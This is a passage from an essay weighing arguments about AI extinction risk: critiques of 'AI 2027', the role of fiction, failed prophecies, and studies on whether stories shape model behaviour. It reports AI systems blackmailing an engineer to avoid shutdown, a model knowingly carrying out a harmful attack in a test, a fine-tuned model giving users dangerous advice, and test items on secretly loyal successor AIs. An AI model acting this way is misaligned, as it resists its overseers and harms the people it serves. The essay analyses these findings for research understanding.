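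In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) directly attacks a forecast, "AI 2027", a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. He begins with its ending, in which a superintelligence waits until people think they have solved alignment, cures most diseases, and kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. One of the scenario's authors, the blogger Scott Alexander, has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker observes that this makes extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028. He adds that 2027, which the authors had considered the most likely year, was then about six weeks away.

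Pinker can make these points without knowing anything about Alexander's friends, but they are weaker than they sound. The comparison with Rubio shows that Alexander's estimate is high, but not that it is wrong. "AI 2027" predicts a breakthrough in AI in 2027 and places the killing three years later. A story that detailed is very unlikely to come true exactly, but Alexander's estimate covers every way AI might wipe us out.

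Pinker made stronger objections in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), arguing that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. Samuel had made a similar argument in reply to Wiener in 1960. Omohundro's chess robot is an answer to both, since it takes resources without any desire to dominate.

Pinker also found it absurd that a machine could be brilliant enough to outwit humanity but too stupid to understand what people meant. The incident at the institute counts against this objection. Mythos 5 could say that an attack would harm real people and still carry it out, so its problem was not a lack of understanding.

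He is more convincing when he says that engineers would not hand control to a powerful machine without testing it. Companies and governments do test their models, and the institute discovered this behaviour in a test, but it ran that test with the internet connected.

### The sceptics' motives

Sceptics have histories and interests too. Samuel worked for IBM, which sold computers, when he told readers of *Science* that machines have no will of their own. Andreessen would lose money if governments stopped AI research. Pinker would be embarrassed to change his mind, because he has defended his position in print since 2018 and this autumn declined Alexander's public challenge to debate it for money. And nearly everyone would prefer the warnings to be false.

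The same arithmetic applies to those who dismiss the danger. Suppose a group would dismiss it with probability 0.9 if it were unreal and 0.8 if it were real. The group's dismissal should then lower a 20 per cent estimate that the danger is real to only about 18 per cent.

*Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (Ballantyne 2015) is about our habit of rejecting what people tell us because we think they are biased. Psychologists have found that people notice bias in others much more readily than in themselves. Someone who can explain away every opponent's belief but has never wondered how they came by their own has probably looked harder for bias in their opponents than in themselves.

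Everyone has some interest in the question, so it helps to listen to people whose interests differ. Cotra notes that scientists outside the AI companies would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone but have much less to gain from speeding up AI development. It also helps when people reach a conclusion that goes against their leanings. METR's reviewers take the danger seriously, so their agreement that Anthropic's July models posed little risk is better evidence than the company's own verdict.

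## Does a long history in fiction make the argument stronger or weaker?

The fear of intelligent machines is older than any of the groups that now promote it, and people draw opposite conclusions from this. Some argue that the idea can hardly be a fashion of 1990s California, since writers have imagined machines replacing us since 1863. Others argue that when a fear has lasted more than 160 years without coming true, human psychology may explain it better than the machines themselves do.

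### Did earlier writers agree?

The early writers' agreement is good evidence only if they reasoned independently and reached the same conclusion. Many were not independent. Turing knew *Erewhon*, Vinge knew Good's work, and Butler and Eliot both started from Darwin. The American historian Henry Adams is a better candidate for an independent thinker. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe how he extrapolated in 1904 from the growth of coal production to a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general. By 1909 he expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" no later than 2025. They say most accounts of the singularity movement overlook him, so he probably had little influence on it. But Adams did not reach Good's conclusion. His law was about human thought speeding up, not machines designing better machines.

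The novelists agree even less. Butler's machines keep us as pets, Eliot's outlast us without noticing, Forster's breaks down, and Čapek's robots revolt because someone gave them feelings. Four writers warning about machines is a reason to worry, but they describe different dangers, so their warnings don't add up to support for any one of them. Today's argument is specifically about capable machines with badly chosen goals, and few of the early writers made it.

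Writers who told stories about dangerous machines did not always believe in the danger. Butler and Eliot both disowned the idea, and Čapek was more interested in people than in robots. Novelists would probably have written about murderous machines whether or not real ones could ever be dangerous, because such machines make good villains. Their stories should therefore barely change our estimate of the danger.

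That leaves people such as Turing, Wiener, Good and Minsky, who meant what they said and did not get their views from the Extropians. They are enough to show that one subculture did not invent the argument. But that is little reason to believe it, since astrology has also had followers in many cultures for more than two thousand years.

### Yudkowsky on fictional evidence

Yudkowsky has done as much as anyone to spread the argument, and he rejects fiction as evidence for it. According to *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, he first used the title's phrase for this mistake in a 2003 talk. He explained the mistake in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He complained that when he brought up advanced AI, more than half the time people's first response was to mention *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

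He argued that storytellers and forecasters want different things. He quoted Bostrom's remark that humanity suddenly going extinct without warning may be much more probable than heroes defeating an army of robots, but nobody sees films about it because it would not be much fun to watch.

A storyteller also has to settle details that nobody can know. Yudkowsky wrote a parody in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 per cent, and a black disc from Stonehenge with 45 per cent. The writer of a real story has to choose one, and every such choice makes the plot less likely to come true. If a plot has ten details, and each has an 80 per cent chance of being right given that the earlier ones are right, the chance that the whole plot is right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent.

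Extra detail often makes a story feel more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. Some were asked about a break together with a Soviet invasion of Poland, and they gave higher figures than those asked about a break for any reason. The higher figures cannot be right, because a break for any reason includes a break together with an invasion. Readers of "AI 2027" risk making the same mistake.

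Yudkowsky thought that viewers don't believe films but still treat them like cases from history, as if the events had happened on some other planet. Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* series. He once treated a novel this way himself. Someone cited a rather weak character in one of Vinge's novels as a sign that Vinge did not expect much from brain implants. Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was treating the character as a real person.

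He was most worried that films determine which possibilities people consider. Suppose the police have a million suspects and no clues, and a detective begins by asking whether a certain dentist did it. Picking one person out of a million takes about twenty yes-or-no answers, and the detective has skipped all of them. Someone who opens a discussion of AI by asking whether it will be like *The Matrix* makes much the same mistake.

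Yudkowsky's rule also counters some criticisms of the argument. Films are not evidence about whether AI is dangerous, so a silly film about AI does not show that AI is safe. A moon landing once sounded like science fiction too, so sounding like science fiction does not make a prediction false.

### The stories people remember

A list of prophetic stories looks impressive partly because whoever compiled it left out the stories that were wrong. Suppose a thousand writers each make a wild guess about the future, with a one in a hundred chance of being close. About ten will seem prophetic, and editors will reprint those ten. To find out whether the writers had any foresight, we would have to take every machine story from, say, ten years of one magazine, record what each predicts, and count the misses as well as the hits, whereas Muehlhauser's timeline includes only the hits.

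With hindsight, people can even choose among one author's predictions. In his 1909 essay, Adams first calculated that thought would reach its limit in 1921. He got 2025 by assuming that the previous stage of history lasted longer. Anyone who wants to present him as a prophet today will naturally quote the later date.

It is also too early to call any of these stories prophetic, because no machine has taken control of the world. Williamson's humanoids resemble something that people now fear, which is good evidence that the fear is old.

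### The argument from failed prophecies

The Irish Times' *AI apocalypse?* (2026) points out that dire predictions have accompanied every supposedly dangerous advance. Philip Ball's *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) adds that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong.

That is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but predictions can be too late as well as too early. Good's date of 1978 was far too early, while Hinton decided in 2023 that his own estimate of 2070 or later was much too late.

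In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026), the political scientist John Mueller collects failed prophecies about other dangers. After the First World War, a British prime minister said that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. Soon after the Second, H. G. Wells wrote that the end of everything we call life was near. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau thought that nothing could prevent a nuclear war. Mueller adds that if we are still here in ten years, people who gave AI a 10 per cent chance of wiping us out can claim to have been 90 per cent right.

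The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed that if something has failed to happen on each of n occasions, the chance that it will happen next time is 1/(n + 2). Mueller quotes six failed prophecies, which gives 1/8, or 12.5 per cent, slightly higher than the figure he mocks. A hundred would give about 1 per cent.

But the rule assumes the occasions are alike, as with repeated tosses of one bent coin. Two of Mueller's six prophecies were about another great war, not the end of civilisation, and none was about machines. So the choice of what to compare AI with matters a great deal.

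| Comparison class | Record so far | Why AI may be different |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that the world will end | All wrong | Nobody would be left to record a correct one |
| New machines that people feared | Many hand-weavers lost their living, but humanity survived and grew richer | Looms cannot plan |
| Species that met a more capable competitor | Many died out | Nobody designed the competitor to be useful |
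| Weapons that could destroy civilisation | No nuclear war since 1945 | The record is short and includes narrow escapes |

Nobody can choose between these classes without first deciding what advanced AI will be like, which is the question the comparison was supposed to answer. The second row is reassuring if advanced AI will be an improved tool, like a better loom, but the third row is a closer match if it will have its own aims and plan better than we do.

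Mueller's explanation of why disaster did not happen also weakens his case. He agrees with a *New York Times* editorial that people can restrain a dangerous innovation once they decide to. If that is why there was no nuclear war, some of the prophecies may have failed because people listened to them.

Our survival so far is very weak evidence about the risk from AI. The argument concerns machines that nobody has built yet, so we would expect to be alive in 2026 whether it is right or wrong. In 1944 no atomic bomb had destroyed a city, but that was no reason to think atomic bombs were harmless.

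Survival will become better evidence if such machines exist. Suppose we think there is a 20 per cent chance that they carry a 5 per cent risk of disaster every year, and an 80 per cent chance that they are harmless. After ten years with them and no disaster, the 20 per cent should fall to about 13 per cent.

A critic can fairly object that "not yet" can be used as an excuse indefinitely. People who use it should say what they expect to see before any disaster, so that others can check. The goal claim makes predictions of this kind, and the Mythos 5 incident was one chance to check them.

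### Does fiction shape what people think about AI?

Critics often assume that films have frightened people about AI. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, says that people overestimate the danger of AI wiping out humanity, and describes an age full of dystopian narratives. She also partly blames popular science fiction for people's habit of attributing emotions and consciousness to AI. She offers no data for these claims.

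Fisher and Severini give a reason to think stories might matter. They argue that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society differ mainly in their beliefs about how technology develops, not in technical knowledge. Such beliefs often come from metaphors and "folk theories", which a good film could supply. They also cite Hinton's view that optimists and pessimists differ in mood, and that he worries because he is "mildly depressed".

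In *Why They Disagree*, first released in December 2025, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied what experts argue about. They used language models to extract each guest's conclusions about AI risk, and the premises behind them, from 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, an interview programme. Two models worked separately on each task and a third combined their answers. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found nothing the models had made up.

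The researchers found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. They compared 9,182 pairs of these conclusions, and the conclusions contradicted each other in 82 per cent of them. They then looked for the root disagreements, those that would remain if the two sides agreed on everything else, and sorted them by type. The table compares the results with what we would expect if people disagreed about each type of premise in proportion to how often they used it.

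| Type of premise | Expected share of root disagreements | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The two sides mostly agreed about what AI can do now and that extinction would be terrible, but they disagreed about which cases to compare AI with. Yann LeCun, for example, argued that every technological breakthrough in history has led to countermeasures. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy in effect replied, in a different episode, that extinction leaves no second chance.

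This suggests that evidence could settle much of the dispute, since people can investigate causes and forecasts. But Koçak and colleagues did not ask what the guests had read or watched, so their study cannot show whether fiction influenced anyone. A guest might have a detailed theory of how machines would escape control and have first found it plausible while watching a film. The guests of one podcast are also a poor sample of the public, who may rely on films much more.

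### Does fiction shape what AI does?

Language models learn from stories too. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, including many novels, then train it to act as a helpful assistant. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) cites an estimate that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA model were fiction. If most of the AIs in the text are treacherous, a model that is told it is an AI might predict that it will act treacherously, and then do so. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

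Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training several small models from scratch and varying only the text about AI. They removed most discussion of AI from one model's training text. For others they added millions of artificial documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AIs behaved badly or well. They then gave the models thousands of questions with two possible answers. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own.

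The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before and after its training as an assistant. After that training, the researchers also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI | Before assistant training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 28% |
| Bad AIs added throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Bad AIs added only in the last tenth | 67% | 42% |
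| Good AIs added throughout | 9% | 9% |

The fall from 45 to 31 per cent is the best evidence that ordinary text about AI makes models behave worse. But the filter removed news and research about AI as well as stories about characters like HAL, so we cannot tell how much of the fall was due to fiction.

Adding documents about bad AIs throughout training had a small and puzzling effect. The effect disappeared on questions the researchers had not written matching documents for, and after assistant training this model even did better than the ordinary one. Bad examples did lasting harm only when they came late in training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later.

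These percentages support only limited conclusions. The ordinary model chose the bad action close to half the time, which is what random guessing would produce. The models were much weaker than today's best, the researchers trained each version only once, and choosing an answer in a quiz is different from acting in the world.

The researchers found that classic novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with an artificial companion, had much less effect than plain descriptions of good AIs. They suggest that novels spend too many words on scenery and other characters, or that small models cannot apply a novel's lesson to a question about shutting down an AI. If good robots in novels have so little effect, bad ones may not have much either, but the experiment did not test this separately.

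In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that Claude's safety training had not prepared it for such situations, and that it therefore fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text about how AIs behave, "most likely" from science fiction. As evidence, they found that the model misbehaved more when the AI in a similar scenario had a name other than Claude. The headline of Leistner's Euronews article about the work, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (2026), left out the "most likely".

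The researchers added stories about admirable AIs, along with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. They did not test the explanation by removing dark stories, so the result shows that good examples help, but not that bad ones caused the problem. Training without any stories, on a small set of conversations in which the model advised people on ethical dilemmas, reduced misbehaviour in the tests almost to zero.

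*Story Imprinting* (2026) tests more directly whether dark stories can do harm, although its characters are all human. The researchers further trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person advises another. In 100 of them, the person asking for help becomes insulting and the adviser, still friendly, starts giving subtly harmful advice. Afterwards, the model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations in which the user insulted it, compared with 0.9 per cent for a model trained only on harmless stories. It never gave harmful advice to polite users. In one conversation with an insulting user, it suggested bypassing a circuit breaker in a kitchen.

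The model was also more likely to copy characters who resembled it. When helpful characters had one odd habit and dismissive characters had another, it mostly picked up the habit of the helpful ones. If ordinary fiction has the same effect, HAL, which is courteous and useful until the crew plan to disconnect it, may be a worse influence than Skynet. A human character in a similar role, such as a treacherous butler, may be as bad as either. But the stories used to train the model were short, nearly identical in form and came at the end of training, whereas a real novel is a tiny part of what a model learns from.

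If such effects hold for the most capable models, people who warn about AI may slightly increase the danger by writing about it. Tice and colleagues based some of their test questions on "AI 2027". But adding good examples worked much better than removing the discussion, so their results do not suggest that anyone should stop writing.

The experiments also affect how to interpret bad behaviour in tests. A model that blackmails someone because AIs do so in stories has not worked out that it needs to survive, as Omohundro's chess robot does. Its behaviour is therefore weaker evidence for the power claim than it seems. The cause affects the remedy, though not the harm to the victim. Better examples might stop a model from imitating villains, but they would not remove the chess robot's reason to stay switched on.
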